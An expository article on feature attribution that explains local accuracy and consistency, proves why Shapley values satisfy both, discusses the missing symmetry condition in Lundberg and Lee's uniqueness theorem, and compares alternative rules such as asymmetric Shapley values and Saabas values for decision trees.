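# Local accuracy and consistency in feature attribution, and whether both can hold

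## What do local accuracy and consistency require?

A feature attribution explains one output of a predictive model by giving each input feature a number. Suppose a model puts a loan applicant's risk of default at 30%, while its average output over all applicants is 10%. A feature attribution divides the 20-point difference among income, existing debt, age and the model's other inputs. Dozens of methods do this. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that two methods applied to the same output often rank the features differently. There is usually no correct answer to check them against, so researchers tend to judge a method by its general properties.

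*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the names local accuracy and consistency, along with SHAP, a family of attribution methods. Local accuracy requires the attributions and the output at a reference point to add up to the output being explained. Consistency requires that a feature's attribution not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present.

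### Baselines, missing features and contributions

Let f be the model and x the input whose output f(x) needs explaining. An attribution always compares x with a baseline, which is either a single reference input, such as all zeros or the average of the data, or a set of reference inputs. In the loan example, the baseline is the pool of all applicants.

To divide the difference between f(x) and the baseline output, a method needs an estimate of what the model would output given only some of the features. A feature is present when it keeps its value from x, and missing when the method withholds that value. The value function v(S) gives the output ascribed to the model when only the features in a set S are present. It equals the baseline output when S is empty and f(x) when S contains every feature.

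A set that includes only some of the features requires a choice about how to fill in the rest, because most models cannot run on a partial input. The simplest choice is to replace each missing feature with its baseline value. For text, Lundberg and Lee describe setting a missing word's count to zero, and for images, they describe replacing a missing patch with an average of the neighbouring patches. Other value functions fill in missing features from data, and they can give different results for the same model. Local accuracy and consistency are both defined for a value function that has already been chosen.

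The marginal contribution of feature i to a set S that does not contain it is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the change in v when i is added to S. The set S is the context, and in a linear model it does not affect the marginal contribution. If the model adds 3 for every unit of some feature, and the feature is two units above its baseline, it adds 6 no matter which other features are present, so 6 is the obvious attribution.

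Credit is harder to assign when features interact. Suppose the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ is explained at (1, 1) against a baseline of (0, 0). It outputs 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise, so v(∅) = v({1}) = v({2}) = 0 and v({1,2}) = 1. Each feature adds nothing on its own and adds 1 when the other is already present, so the model's outputs alone don't determine how to divide that 1 between them.

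Lundberg and Lee treat the explanation as a small model in its own right:

g(z′) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢz′ᵢ

Here z′ᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is missing, φᵢ is the attribution of feature i, and φ₀ is the baseline output. For any set of features, g equals φ₀ plus the attributions of the features in the set. Lundberg and Lee showed that six earlier methods produce explanations of this form. The methods differ in how they choose the φᵢ.

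### The three properties

Lundberg and Lee list local accuracy, missingness and consistency.

Local accuracy requires the explanation to match the model at the explained input. Write x′ for the list of ones and zeros that marks which features are present in x. Then

f(x) = g(x′) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢx′ᵢ

Usually every feature is present, and local accuracy then requires only that the attributions add up to f(x) − φ₀. A reader can therefore take an attribution of 0.5 as half a unit of the model's output and know that the attributions leave nothing out. Local accuracy does not determine how the total is divided among the features. For the model x₁x₂, when f(x) − φ₀ = 1, the pairs (0.5, 0.5), (1, 0) and (7, −6) all satisfy it.

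Missingness requires that a feature marked as absent from the explained input receive an attribution of zero:

if x′ᵢ = 0, then φᵢ = 0

For example, if a word does not occur in the document, its term in the sum above is multiplied by zero, so local accuracy would allow any φᵢ, but missingness requires φᵢ = 0. All the methods that Lundberg and Lee reviewed have this property, so it does little to distinguish them. Later authors use the name for slightly different conditions. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) apply it to a feature that does not change v in any context, which game theorists call a dummy or null player. Sarpong and Commey apply it to a feature whose value in x equals its baseline value.

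Consistency involves two models, f and f′, with value functions v and v′ at the same input x. If

v′(S ∪ {i}) − v′(S) ≥ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) for every set S without i,

then φᵢ(f′, x) ≥ φᵢ(f, x)

Consistency rules out an attribution that falls when a feature's influence rises. Influence is signed, so it has risen if the feature used to lower the output by 3 and now lowers it by 1. The inequality has to hold in every context, so if a feature's influence rises in one context and falls in another, consistency places no restriction on its attribution.

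Consistency also implies that a feature's attribution depends only on its own marginal contributions. If feature i has the same marginal contributions in f and f′, the inequality holds in both directions, so neither attribution can be lower than the other and they must be equal.

### The Shapley value and a worked example

The Shapley value is an attribution rule from game theory that has all three properties. Let the features arrive one at a time, credit each with the change in v at the moment it arrives, and average the credits over all possible orders of arrival. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. With M features in all, the formula is

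φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the probability that, in a random order, exactly the members of S arrive before i.

With two features there are two orders, and each context has a weight of one half. For the model x₁x₂:

φ₁ = ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5, and φ₂ is the same.

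Now change the model to f′(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ + 0.2x₁. This gives v′({1}) = 0.2, v′({2}) = 0 and v′({1,2}) = 1.2. Feature 1 used to add 0 alone and 1 after feature 2; it now adds 0.2 and 1.2, which is 0.2 more in both contexts. Feature 2 still adds 0 alone, and after feature 1 it adds 1.2 − 0.2 = 1, as before. The Shapley attributions are

φ₁ = ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 1.2 = 0.7

φ₂ = ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5

The attributions add up to 1.2, the new output. Feature 1's attribution rose by the amount that feature gained, and feature 2's stayed the same.

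Neither local accuracy nor consistency implies the other. A rule that splits every output equally between the features would give (0.5, 0.5) for the old model f and (0.6, 0.6) for the new model f′. The totals are right in both cases, so the rule is locally accurate. It is not consistent, because feature 2's attribution drops from 0.6 to 0.5 when we go from f′ back to f, even though none of its marginal contributions falls. A rule that gives every feature zero in every model is consistent, but it is locally accurate only when the output equals the baseline output.

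With more than two features, the contexts no longer have equal weight. Lundberg and Lee used a story about three men who win money according to the best score any of them gets on a quiz. The men score 5, 4 and 0, and the prize is $5. For three players, the formula gives a weight of ⅓ to joining first, ⅓ to joining last, and ⅙ to each of the two ways of joining second. The first man adds $5 if he joins first, $1 after the second man, $5 after the third and $1 after both, for a weighted average of $3. The second man adds $4 if he joins first or after the third man, and nothing once the first man is there, for an average of $2. The third man never adds anything and receives nothing.

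All these numbers depend on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey show this with the same model x₁x₂ at the same input (1, 1). If the baseline is (1, 0) instead of (0, 0), feature 1 already has its baseline value and contributes nothing in any context, so the Shapley attributions become (0, 1). Both sets of attributions are locally accurate, but they explain the change in output from different baselines.

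### Game theory and cost sharing

Game theorists stated both properties decades before Lundberg and Lee named them local accuracy and consistency. Lloyd Shapley published his value in 1953 as a solution for games with any number of players, where v(S) is what a group S of players can secure by cooperating. Shubik (1984), in *The Cooperative Form, the Value and the Allocation of Joint Costs*, recalls suggesting in 1962 that a firm could treat Shapley's axioms as accounting conventions and use them to assign shared costs to its divisions. In that setting, local accuracy means that the costs assigned to the divisions add up to the total shared cost.

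Shapley's version of the requirement is a single axiom that contains both local accuracy and the null-player reading of missingness. As given in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value*, the axiom requires that if v depends only on the players in some set T, those players share exactly v(T) among themselves. Adding a player who contributes nothing to T leaves the amount to be shared unchanged, so that player's share must be zero.

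Consistency comes from H. Peyton Young, who called it strong monotonicity. In *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* (1982), he defined it as a comparison of one player's claims in different games with the same set of players, and proved that the Shapley value is the only symmetric and efficient rule that satisfies it. (Symmetry means that two players with the same marginal contributions receive the same amount.) His reason for wanting the property is clearest in *Cost Allocation* (1985), where the players are divisions of a firm and v(S) is the cost of running the divisions in S. If a manager cuts the costs her division adds in every context and the accounting rule then charges her more, the rule rewards waste, which Young called a perverse incentive.

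Real rules have this defect. In the 1930s the Tennessee Valley Authority, a US public agency, had to divide the cost of its dams among navigation, flood control and power. The textbook method that grew out of that problem first gives each purpose a basic charge equal to what the project would save by dropping that purpose. It then divides the leftover cost in proportion to the gap between each purpose's basic charge and the cost of serving that purpose alone. The charges always add up to the total. Young applied the method to a version of the TVA's figures with a total cost of $515 million, then added an overrun of $3 million. Power's charge fell by $169,000 because the overrun raised every purpose's basic charge by $3 million but reduced the leftover by $6 million, and power had been paying nearly two thirds of the leftover. The Shapley value would have added $1 million to each charge.

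Because several fields arrived at the same conditions separately, readers will meet them under several names.

| Name | Where it appears | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Game theory | Local accuracy |
| Break-even requirement | Cost allocation | Local accuracy |
| Completeness | Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes between baseline and input | Local accuracy |
| Summation-to-delta | DeepLIFT, which passes credit backwards through a neural network | Local accuracy |
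| Conservation | Layer-wise relevance propagation, a relative of DeepLIFT | Local accuracy, imposed at every layer |
| Strong monotonicity | Game theory and cost allocation | Consistency |

Two other labels can be confusing. Lundberg and colleagues write that game theorists know local accuracy as "additivity", but in game theory additivity normally means that the attributions for the sum of two games equal the sum of the attributions for each. They also call consistency "monotonicity", a word that Young reserves for a weaker condition, which covers only the case where the sets containing a player rise in value and all other sets stay fixed. The equal split satisfies this weaker condition but not consistency.

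### Common misreadings

Local accuracy requires the attributions to add up to the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. If the applicant's true risk of default is 5% but the model gives 30%, the attributions must still add up to 30%. The property applies only to the output at the explained input and places no condition on the outputs around it. For the model x₁x₂, the Shapley attributions give g(z′) = 0.5z′₁ + 0.5z′₂. This matches the model when both features are present and when neither is, but with only feature 1 present, g gives 0.5 and the model gives 0. Lundberg and Lee say that local methods try to keep g close to the model for inputs near x, but local accuracy, their first property, doesn't require this. How well an explanation reproduces the model near x is called local fidelity.

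Consistency compares two models at one input, not two values of a feature within one model. Take a model with a single input, f(x) = x(2 − x), and a baseline of 0. The feature's attribution is 1 at x = 1 and 0 at x = 2. Both attributions are correct, and the drop violates neither local accuracy nor consistency. Consistency also does not guarantee that two similar applicants will receive similar explanations. Sarpong and Commey list that as a different property, Lipschitz stability, which limits how fast attributions can change as the input changes. If a method relies on random sampling and gives slightly different numbers on two runs, the difference is estimation error.

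Consistency by itself only constrains how a feature's attribution in one model compares with the same feature's attribution in another. Lundberg and colleagues write that it makes comparisons among feature importance values meaningful, but ranking features within a model requires more. Symmetry is also needed to conclude that, within one model, a feature that contributes at least as much as another in every context must receive at least as large an attribution.

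"Consistent" has other technical meanings. Statisticians call an estimator consistent if it converges on the true quantity as the sample grows. In game theory, an allocation rule is consistent if, whenever some players' shares are fixed and the rule is applied again to what remains, the other players get the same amounts as before. The best-known rule with that property is the nucleolus, which makes the worst-off group of players as well off as possible. It is not consistent in Lundberg and Lee's sense. Young applied it to Swedish municipalities sharing the cost of a water system, and when the total cost rose by 4 million crowns, one group's charge fell by 490,000.

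## Can one method satisfy both, and is it the only one?

The Shapley value satisfies both local accuracy and consistency for any value function. It is also the only rule with both properties that satisfies symmetry, which means that features with equal marginal contributions get equal attributions. Without symmetry, infinitely many rules have both properties. Lundberg and Lee's statement of the uniqueness theorem, the best known in machine learning, leaves out symmetry, so it is wrong as stated.

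### Why the Shapley value has both properties

*The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information*, Aaron Fisher's comment on Lundberg and Lee's paper, describes a hypothetical analyst who estimates the probability that a health worker has COVID-19. The analyst can learn three facts: the worker has no dry cough, has a fever, and has a positive nasal swab. The estimate depends on which of these facts the analyst knows.

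| Facts known | Estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| Cough | 0.05 |
| Fever | 0.20 |
| Swab | 0.96 |
| Cough and fever | 0.15 |
| Cough and swab | 0.93 |
| Fever and swab | 0.99 |
| All three | 0.98 |

Suppose the analyst learns about the fever first, then the swab, then the cough. The estimate moves from 0.10 to 0.20, then to 0.99, then to 0.98. If we credit each fact with the change it causes, the fever gets 0.10, the swab 0.79 and the cough −0.01. These add up to 0.88, which is the final estimate minus the starting one. Any order gives the same total, because each step starts where the previous one ended and the intermediate estimates cancel. A rule that credits features in one fixed order is therefore locally accurate.

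Such a rule is also consistent. In a fixed order, a feature's attribution is its marginal contribution to the set of features before it. If the model changes and none of the feature's marginal contributions falls, its attribution does not fall either, because it is one of those contributions.

Averaging over orders preserves both local accuracy and consistency. The credits add up to 0.88 in every order, so their averages add up to 0.88 too. An average with non-negative weights also cannot fall when every number in it rises or stays the same. The Shapley value is the average that gives all six orders the same weight. It is −0.03 for the cough, 0.07 for the fever and 0.84 for the swab. But the argument also works for unequal weights, as long as none is negative and they add up to 1.

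### Young's uniqueness theorem

Young proved that only the Shapley value combines local accuracy, consistency and symmetry. He circulated the proof in 1982 and published it in 1985. The proof uses the fact that, under consistency, a feature's attribution depends only on that feature's marginal contributions.

The proof also needs a set of building blocks. For any set R of features, the primitive game v_R equals 1 when every member of R is present and 0 otherwise. The model x₁x₂, explained at (1, 1) against a baseline of (0, 0), is the primitive game for R = {1, 2}. If we measure outputs from the baseline, so that v(∅) = 0, we can write every value function as a sum of multiples of primitive games:

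v = Σ c_R v_R

The Shapley value divides each c_R equally among the members of R, so

φᵢ = Σ c_R / |R|, summed over the sets R that contain i

Young shows by induction that any rule with the three properties must give this answer. His working paper covers only games in which separate groups never lose by merging, so he has to start from a symmetric game and subtract primitive games from it. A model's value function need not satisfy that restriction, and without it the proof is a shorter induction on the number of terms in the sum.

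1. If there are no terms, v is zero everywhere. All features then have the same marginal contributions, so symmetry makes their attributions equal. Local accuracy makes them add up to zero, so each one is zero.
2. Now assume that the rule agrees with the Shapley value whenever the sum has at most n terms, and take a value function with n + 1 terms.
   - If a feature lies outside at least one of the sets R, delete that term. The feature adds nothing to v_R in any context, so its marginal contributions stay the same and so does its attribution. The shorter sum has n terms, so the attribution is the Shapley value.
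   - If some features belong to every R, they all have the same marginal contributions, and symmetry gives them equal attributions. Local accuracy fixes their total, because the attributions of all the other features are already known. The Shapley value meets the same two requirements, so the rule agrees with it here as well.

In a two-feature example of the induction, v({1}) = v({2}) = 1 and v({1,2}) = 3. This game is the sum of three primitive games, one each for {1}, {2} and {1,2}, all with a coefficient of 1. Deleting the game for {2} doesn't change feature 1's attribution and leaves two games with a total of 2. Deleting the game for {1} from these doesn't change feature 2's attribution and leaves only the game for {1,2}, which symmetry splits into 0.5 for each feature. Feature 2 therefore receives 0.5 in the two-game sum, and local accuracy leaves 1.5 for feature 1. Feature 1 also receives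 1.5 in the original game, and by the same steps, so does feature 2.

Young points out that this proof never uses the inequality in the definition of consistency, only the weaker fact that equal marginal contributions lead to equal attributions. Shapley's own axioms imply the same fact through linearity (the attributions for a weighted sum of games are the same weighted sum of the separate attributions) and the rule that a player who adds nothing receives nothing. Young's result gives the converse, that this fact implies linearity when local accuracy and symmetry also hold. Besner (2019), in *Parallel axiomatizations of weighted and multiweighted Shapley values, random order values*, says symmetry is strong enough to make the monotonic part of consistency redundant. He also quotes Young as saying that he stated the stronger property anyway because it seemed the most relevant to applications.

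Young's theorem is about games, but it carries over to models because any list of values v(S) is the value function of some model. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (Van Batenburg, 2025), a University of Amsterdam bachelor thesis, shows how to construct such a model. Each set S corresponds to one partly filled-in input, and we define the model to output v(S) at that input. This works whenever different sets correspond to different inputs.

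The theorem therefore applies to a method that has the three properties for every possible model. The induction moves from one model to another by deleting terms, and it fails if the method has the properties only for some models. Consistency constrains a method only when there are two models to compare, so Young's theorem does not show that a single output, taken alone, has only one acceptable explanation.

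### The claim that symmetry is redundant

Lundberg and Lee's Theorem 1 states that only one additive explanation has local accuracy, missingness and consistency, and that its attributions are the Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee rely on Young for the proof but drop his symmetry condition, arguing in a supplement that consistency already implies it. They conclude that any method not based on Shapley values must violate local accuracy, consistency or both.

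Consistency does not imply symmetry, because it involves no comparison between features. Fisher and van Batenburg both trace the mistake to Equation 9 of the supplement, which Lundberg and Lee derive by swapping features i and j. Van Batenburg notes that this swap is valid only if symmetry already holds. According to Fisher, the proof implicitly assumes that renaming the features cannot affect the explanation, and game theorists have shown that this assumption is stronger than symmetry.

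In Van Batenburg's counterexample, as in the worked induction, each feature adds 1 on its own and the two together give 3. A rule that always credits feature 2 first gives the attributions (2, 1), and one that always credits feature 1 first gives (1, 2). Both rules are locally accurate, and both are consistent because each follows a fixed order. Neither is symmetric, because the two features have identical marginal contributions (1 alone, and 2 after the other) but receive different attributions. The Shapley value gives (1.5, 1.5).

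Fisher proves that any weighting of the orders has both properties. In this example, if the order with feature 2 first has weight w, the attributions are (1 + w, 2 − w), so feature 1's attribution can be anything from 1 to 2.

Lundberg and Lee's conclusion still holds for methods that ignore how the features are named or ordered. Young's theorem applies to these methods, so any of them that differs from the Shapley value must lack local accuracy or consistency. But a researcher who wants only those two properties does not have to use Shapley values.

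Recent papers still repeat the theorem without symmetry. Pollard and Wray (2025), in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, use Shapley values to measure how much AI models rely on a video's frames when answering questions about it. They list symmetry among the game-theoretic axioms, but for explanations they cite Lundberg and Lee as showing that local accuracy, missingness and consistency alone guarantee uniqueness. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) makes the same claim and credits it to an earlier paper. Sarpong and Commey restate Theorem 1 with its three conditions and refer readers to the original proof.

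The mistake affects the justification for the values Pollard and Wray compute, but not their measurements, because those values weight all orders equally. Local accuracy and consistency give no reason to prefer equal weights, so a paper that uses equal weights needs to argue for symmetry.

### Inputs with absent features

Van Batenburg found two more problems, which arise only when some features are absent from the explained input.

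One problem is in Lundberg and Lee's printed formula. It sums over sets of present features, but its weights count all M features, including the absent ones. Suppose there are three features and the third is absent. Let v be 0 for the empty set, 2 for {1,2} and 1 for every other set. The output to explain is v({1,2}) = 2, but the formula gives ½ to feature 1, ½ to feature 2 and 0 to feature 3, for a total of 1. If the weights count only the two present features, each of them receives 1 and the total is 2.

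Symmetry can also contradict missingness. Suppose there are two features and the second is absent, with v({1}) = v({2}) = 1 and v({1,2}) = 2. Missingness requires feature 2 to have an attribution of zero. The two features have the same marginal contributions, so symmetry requires feature 1 to have zero as well. But the output at the explained input is v({1}) = 1, and local accuracy requires feature 1 to receive all of it, so no rule can satisfy all three properties here.

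Van Batenburg corrects the theorem by applying symmetry and consistency only to present features and the sets they form. He then proves that the Shapley value, computed over the present features, is the only explanation with local accuracy, missingness and these restricted forms of symmetry and consistency. When every feature is present, the restrictions make no difference.

### Every rule for two features

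With two features, it is possible to write down every rule that has both local accuracy and consistency. Set v(∅) = 0 again, and let

s = v({1,2}) − v({1}) − v({2})

The interaction between the two features, s, is positive when they reinforce each other and negative when they overlap. Each feature i adds v({i}) on its own and v({i}) + s after the other feature.

Under consistency, each attribution depends only on the feature's own marginal contributions, so φ₁ depends only on v({1}) and s, and φ₂ depends only on v({2}) and s. Local accuracy requires φ₁ + φ₂ = v({1}) + v({2}) + s, which we can rearrange as

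φ₁ − v({1}) = v({2}) + s − φ₂

The left side does not vary with v({2}), and the right side does not vary with v({1}). Because the two sides are equal, neither can vary with v({1}) or v({2}), so both must be a function of s alone. Call this function k(s). Then

φ₁ = v({1}) + k(s)

φ₂ = v({2}) + s − k(s)

Each feature is credited with what it adds on its own, and the only thing left to decide is how to divide the interaction.

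The inequality in consistency limits the choice of k. If feature 1 adds d more than before when it comes after feature 2, but the same as before on its own, then s rises by d and φ₁ changes by k(s + d) − k(s). This change must not be negative, so k can never decrease. If feature 1 instead adds d more on its own, but the same as before after feature 2, then s falls by d and φ₁ changes by d − [k(s) − k(s − d)]. This change must not be negative either, so k can rise by at most d over a step of length d. Together, these conditions mean that the slope of k must lie between 0 and 1. The same reasoning for feature 2 gives the same limits, and every k within them produces a rule with both local accuracy and consistency.

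When v({1}) = v({2}), the two features have the same marginal contributions, so symmetry requires their attributions to be equal. That gives k(s) = s − k(s), so k(s) = s/2. Symmetry applies directly only in this case, but k depends only on s, so the same formula holds in every other case. The result is the Shapley value, and this derivation does not use the slope limits.

Weighting the two orders gives k(s) = ws, a straight line through zero, where w is the weight of the order that starts with feature 2. But k does not have to be a straight line. *Marginalist and efficient values for TU games* (Khmelnitskaya, 1999) gives a min–max rule for two players. One player receives the smaller of her marginal contributions and the other the larger of his, so k(s) is s when s is negative and 0 otherwise. Besner gives a milder example, where k(s) is s/3 when s is negative and s/2 otherwise.

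The table compares these rules in two cases. In both, each feature gives 1 on its own. In one case the two features together give 3, so s = 1. In the other they together give 1, so s = −1 and either feature alone gives the full output.

| Rule | k(s) | Together 3 | Together 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 always first | 0 | (1, 2) | (1, 0) |
| Feature 2 always first | s | (2, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Shapley value | s/2 | (1.5, 1.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
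| Min–max rule | s if negative, otherwise 0 | (1, 2) | (0, 1) |
| Besner's rule | s/3 if negative, otherwise s/2 | (1.5, 1.5) | (0.67, 0.33) |

The min–max rule assigns the whole gain to feature 2 when the features reinforce each other, and the whole loss to feature 1 when they overlap. The rule is locally accurate and consistent, although it is hard to think of a reason to explain a model this way.

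The function k also does not have to satisfy k(0) = 0. If k(s) = ½ for every s, feature 1 receives an extra half unit and feature 2 receives half a unit less, even when feature 1 never changes the output. Khmelnitskaya lists a fixed transfer of this kind as an example of a rule with both properties. Missingness as Lundberg and Lee define it allows the transfer when both features are present. The null-player version excludes it and requires k(0) = 0.

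### Three or more features

Fisher left open whether every rule with both properties is a weighting of the orders. The min–max rule and Besner's rule show that this is false for two features. For three or more, Khmelnitskaya claimed in 1999 that only order-weighted rules have both properties, provided that features that contribute nothing receive nothing. Khmelnitskaya (2009) withdrew the result in an erratum because an example in her paper refuted it.

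The two-feature rules give a counterexample. Feature 1 always comes first and receives v({1}). Features 2 and 3 divide what remains using any permitted k, where s is their interaction when feature 1 is already present. This method is locally accurate and consistent, but if k is a bent line such as the min–max rule's, no weighting of the six orders reproduces the method. In Khmelnitskaya's example, which has the same structure, the order of the last two players is random, with probabilities that depend on how strongly they interact.

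Additivity, in the game theorists' sense, rules out the bent lines. It is convenient for a model that averages the outputs of several smaller models, because its attributions are then the averages of the smaller models' attributions. With two features, additivity and the slope limits make k a straight line through zero. For any number of features, Besner cites a 1988 theorem by Robert Weber, which implies that local accuracy, consistency and additivity together allow only the order-weighted rules.

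Besner also proves that a weaker condition can replace additivity, provided that every attribution is zero when the value function is zero. The condition applies to pairs of features that add nothing unless both are present. If the joint value of a group containing both features changes, the two must share the change in the same ratio in every model. The min–max rule fails this condition because it gives all of a change in s to feature 2 when s is positive and to feature 1 when s is negative.

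### Should features with equal contributions receive equal credit?

The choice between the Shapley value and other weightings depends on whether symmetry is desirable. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, argue that it often is not. They fill in missing features from the distribution of those features given the known ones. If two features determine each other, knowing either one tells us as much as knowing both, so they have the same marginal contributions, as in the right-hand column of the table above. Symmetry then splits the credit equally between them. But if one causes the other, Frye and colleagues might want to give the cause all the credit.

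Asymmetric Shapley values are order-weighted attributions whose weights reflect causal knowledge. The version that Frye and colleagues call distal uses only orders in which known causes come before their effects. A cause receives credit for everything it reveals about later features, and each effect receives credit only for what it adds. The proximate version reverses the orders and favours immediate causes. Neither version needs a complete causal graph. If the analyst knows only that one feature comes before the rest, all orders of the remaining features can keep equal weight.

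Frye and colleagues tested the distal version on US census data. They trained a neural network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, then placed age, sex, native country and race before eight other features, including marital status and education. They averaged the attributions over the people in a held-out test set, so the totals divide up the model's accuracy rather than a single prediction. Sex had a fairly small Shapley value but the largest asymmetric value of any feature, at roughly 3% of the accuracy. Both sets of attributions have the same total, but the Shapley values give marital status, occupation and working hours some of the credit that the asymmetric values give to sex.

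They incorrectly write that asymmetric Shapley values are the only attributions with local accuracy, linearity and zero credit for features that contribute nothing. Besner's summary of earlier results shows that these three conditions allow a larger class. With two features, for example, k(s) = 2s satisfies all three, and for the model x₁x₂ it gives the attributions (2, −1). This amounts to giving one of the two orders a negative weight. Consistency excludes this k because its slope is 2.

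Fisher objects to symmetry on different grounds. A doctor who suspects a broken arm almost always examines it before ordering an x-ray. The examination can change the estimate a lot when it comes first but hardly at all after the x-ray, yet the Shapley value gives both orders equal weight. In the COVID-19 example, the fever's attribution is 0.07 when all orders have equal weight, 0.10 when the swab always comes last, and 0.04 when it always comes first. Fisher also doubts that the original argument for symmetry carries over from game theory. If recruiting a player costs money, we can subtract the cost from what the team earns, after which the order of recruitment hardly matters, but we can't subtract the price of an x-ray from a probability.

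These are good reasons to allow unequal weights, but they don't determine what the weights should be. Even with a complete causal graph, the distal and proximate versions can give very different attributions for the same model. In the census example, putting sex first measures how much it reveals about income before anything else is known, and putting it last measures what it adds once job and marital status are known. An analyst might want either number, but could also choose the order that makes a sensitive feature look unimportant. Checking for local accuracy and consistency would not reveal this.

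Frye and colleagues' objection also depends on how they fill in missing features. If the filled-in values don't depend on the known features, and the model uses only one of two features that determine each other, adding the other feature never changes v. The two features then have different marginal contributions, so symmetry does not require them to split the credit equally. The feature the model uses gets all the credit, whether it is the cause or the effect.

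Equal weights are a sensible default when nobody can defend a particular order. Fisher accepts them for debugging, alongside other methods. When an analyst does have an order in mind, the choice of weights needs to be reported along with the value function. To compute asymmetric values with the R and Python software that *shapr* (2025) describes, the user must supply a causal ordering, which can group features that have no order among themselves.

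## Which common methods satisfy only one of the two?

Young's theorem implies that, for a fixed value function, a symmetric method other than the Shapley value can be locally accurate or consistent, but not both.

Several popular methods lack symmetry, so the theorem does not determine whether they satisfy both properties. A more direct test is to compare two models in which a feature has the same marginal contributions. If a method gives the feature different attributions in the two models, the method is inconsistent. Methods that use a model's internal structure, such as the order of splits in a decision tree or the weights in a neural network, often fail this test because models with different structures can have the same value function.

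### Saabas values for decision trees

In a decision tree, an input starts at the root and passes through a series of splits. At each split, the value of one feature determines which branch the input takes, and the leaf at the end holds the output. Ando Saabas described a fast way to explain such an output in a blog post:

1. At every point in the tree, average the outputs of all the training examples that pass through it.
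2. Follow the explained input from the root to its leaf.
3. At each split, credit the change in the average to the feature used for that split.
4. If the model is a sum of many trees, add up each feature's credits over all the trees.

The credits add up to the output minus the average at the root, so the method is locally accurate. It also takes little compute, since it needs only one pass down each tree. Lundberg and Lee (2017) report in *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* that XGBoost, a popular package for building tree models, used this method to explain single predictions.

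*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) shows that the method is inconsistent, using two small trees that take fever and cough as inputs. Model A outputs 80 for a patient with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else. Model B adds 10 to this output whenever the patient has a cough. The four combinations of symptoms are equally common. The value functions below are for a patient with both symptoms, with an unknown symptom averaged over all patients.

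| Symptoms known | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 25 |
| Fever | 40 | 45 |
| Cough | 40 | 50 |
| Both | 80 | 90 |

In model A, cough adds 20 on its own and 40 after fever. In model B, it adds 25 and 45. Both contributions rise by 5 rather than 10 because half the patients in the baseline already have a cough. Fever adds 20 on its own and 40 after cough in both models.

Tree A splits on fever first. The average along the patient's path goes from 20 to 40 to 80, so fever receives 20 and cough receives 40. Cough is more informative in model B, so tree B splits on it first. The average then goes from 25 to 50 to 90, so cough receives 25 and fever receives 40.

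| | Model A: fever | Model A: cough | Model B: fever | Model B: cough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saabas | 20 | 40 | 40 | 25 |
| Shapley | 30 | 30 | 30 | 35 |

From model A to model B, cough's Saabas attribution falls from 40 to 25 even though cough contributes more in every context. Fever's attribution doubles even though its contributions have not changed. Someone comparing the attributions in model B would conclude that fever matters more, although cough contributes at least as much in every context. Both rows have the correct totals, 60 for model A and 65 for model B, so checking the sum would not reveal the problem.

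Saabas values are inconsistent because the feature order they use changes with the tree. If tree B split on fever first, as tree A does, the averages would be 25, 45 and 90, and cough would receive 45 instead of 25, even though the model would compute the same function. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg et al.) argues that Saabas values must be inconsistent because they use a single order instead of averaging over all orders, but a rule that uses the same single order for every model is consistent.

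The method also gives more credit to features near the leaves. Suppose a model outputs 80 if a patient has all four of a set of symptoms and 0 otherwise, and each symptom occurs independently in half of all patients. For a patient with all four, the average outputs along the path are 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80. The method credits the first split with 5 and the last with 40, although the four symptoms play identical roles and each has a Shapley value of 18.75. Lundberg and colleagues find this especially troubling because tree-building algorithms choose the most informative features first, so the features with the least credit are likely to be the most important.

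Averaging over many trees reduces the bias. If we average the Saabas values of the two possible trees for model B, fever gets 30 and cough gets 35, which are the Shapley values. Lundberg and colleagues prove that the average equals the Shapley values for any number of binary features if the ensemble is infinite and each tree splits on random features until it has used them all. Real ensembles are finite and split on features that improve prediction, so they do not represent all feature orders equally.

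### Do the differences matter in practice?

Lundberg and colleagues showed model A's tree to 34 people recruited online and told them it gave the risk of a disease. A patient's risk had gone from 20 to 80 after both symptoms were discovered, and the participants had to divide the 60 points between fever and cough. Most often, they split the points equally. A smaller group gave more to fever, which the tree splits on first, and fewer still gave more to cough, as Saabas values do. In a later study with four simple models, they found that Saabas values differed from the most popular answers for the AND, OR and exclusive-or models. These results support symmetry more than consistency, because participants explained one output at a time and never had to say how an explanation should change when the model does.

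Lundberg and Lee compared Shapley values with Saabas values on data from 518 participants in an Alzheimer's study. They trained 300 trees to predict a cognitive score from 200 measures of gene activity, then grouped participants with similar attributions. Grouping by Shapley values explained more of the variation in the score than grouping by Saabas values, and both did better than grouping by the raw gene data. Since both sets of attributions add up to the same predictions, the difference must come from how the methods divide each prediction among the genes. The test covers only one dataset and does not measure how much of the improvement is due to consistency.

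### Gain and other global scores

Many packages also report a single importance score for each feature over a whole dataset. The usual score for tree models is gain, the total reduction in prediction error from all the splits on a feature. Lundberg and Lee note that XGBoost, scikit-learn and the R package gbm all used it by default. Gain resembles the Saabas method, but it uses the fall in error at each split instead of the change in output.

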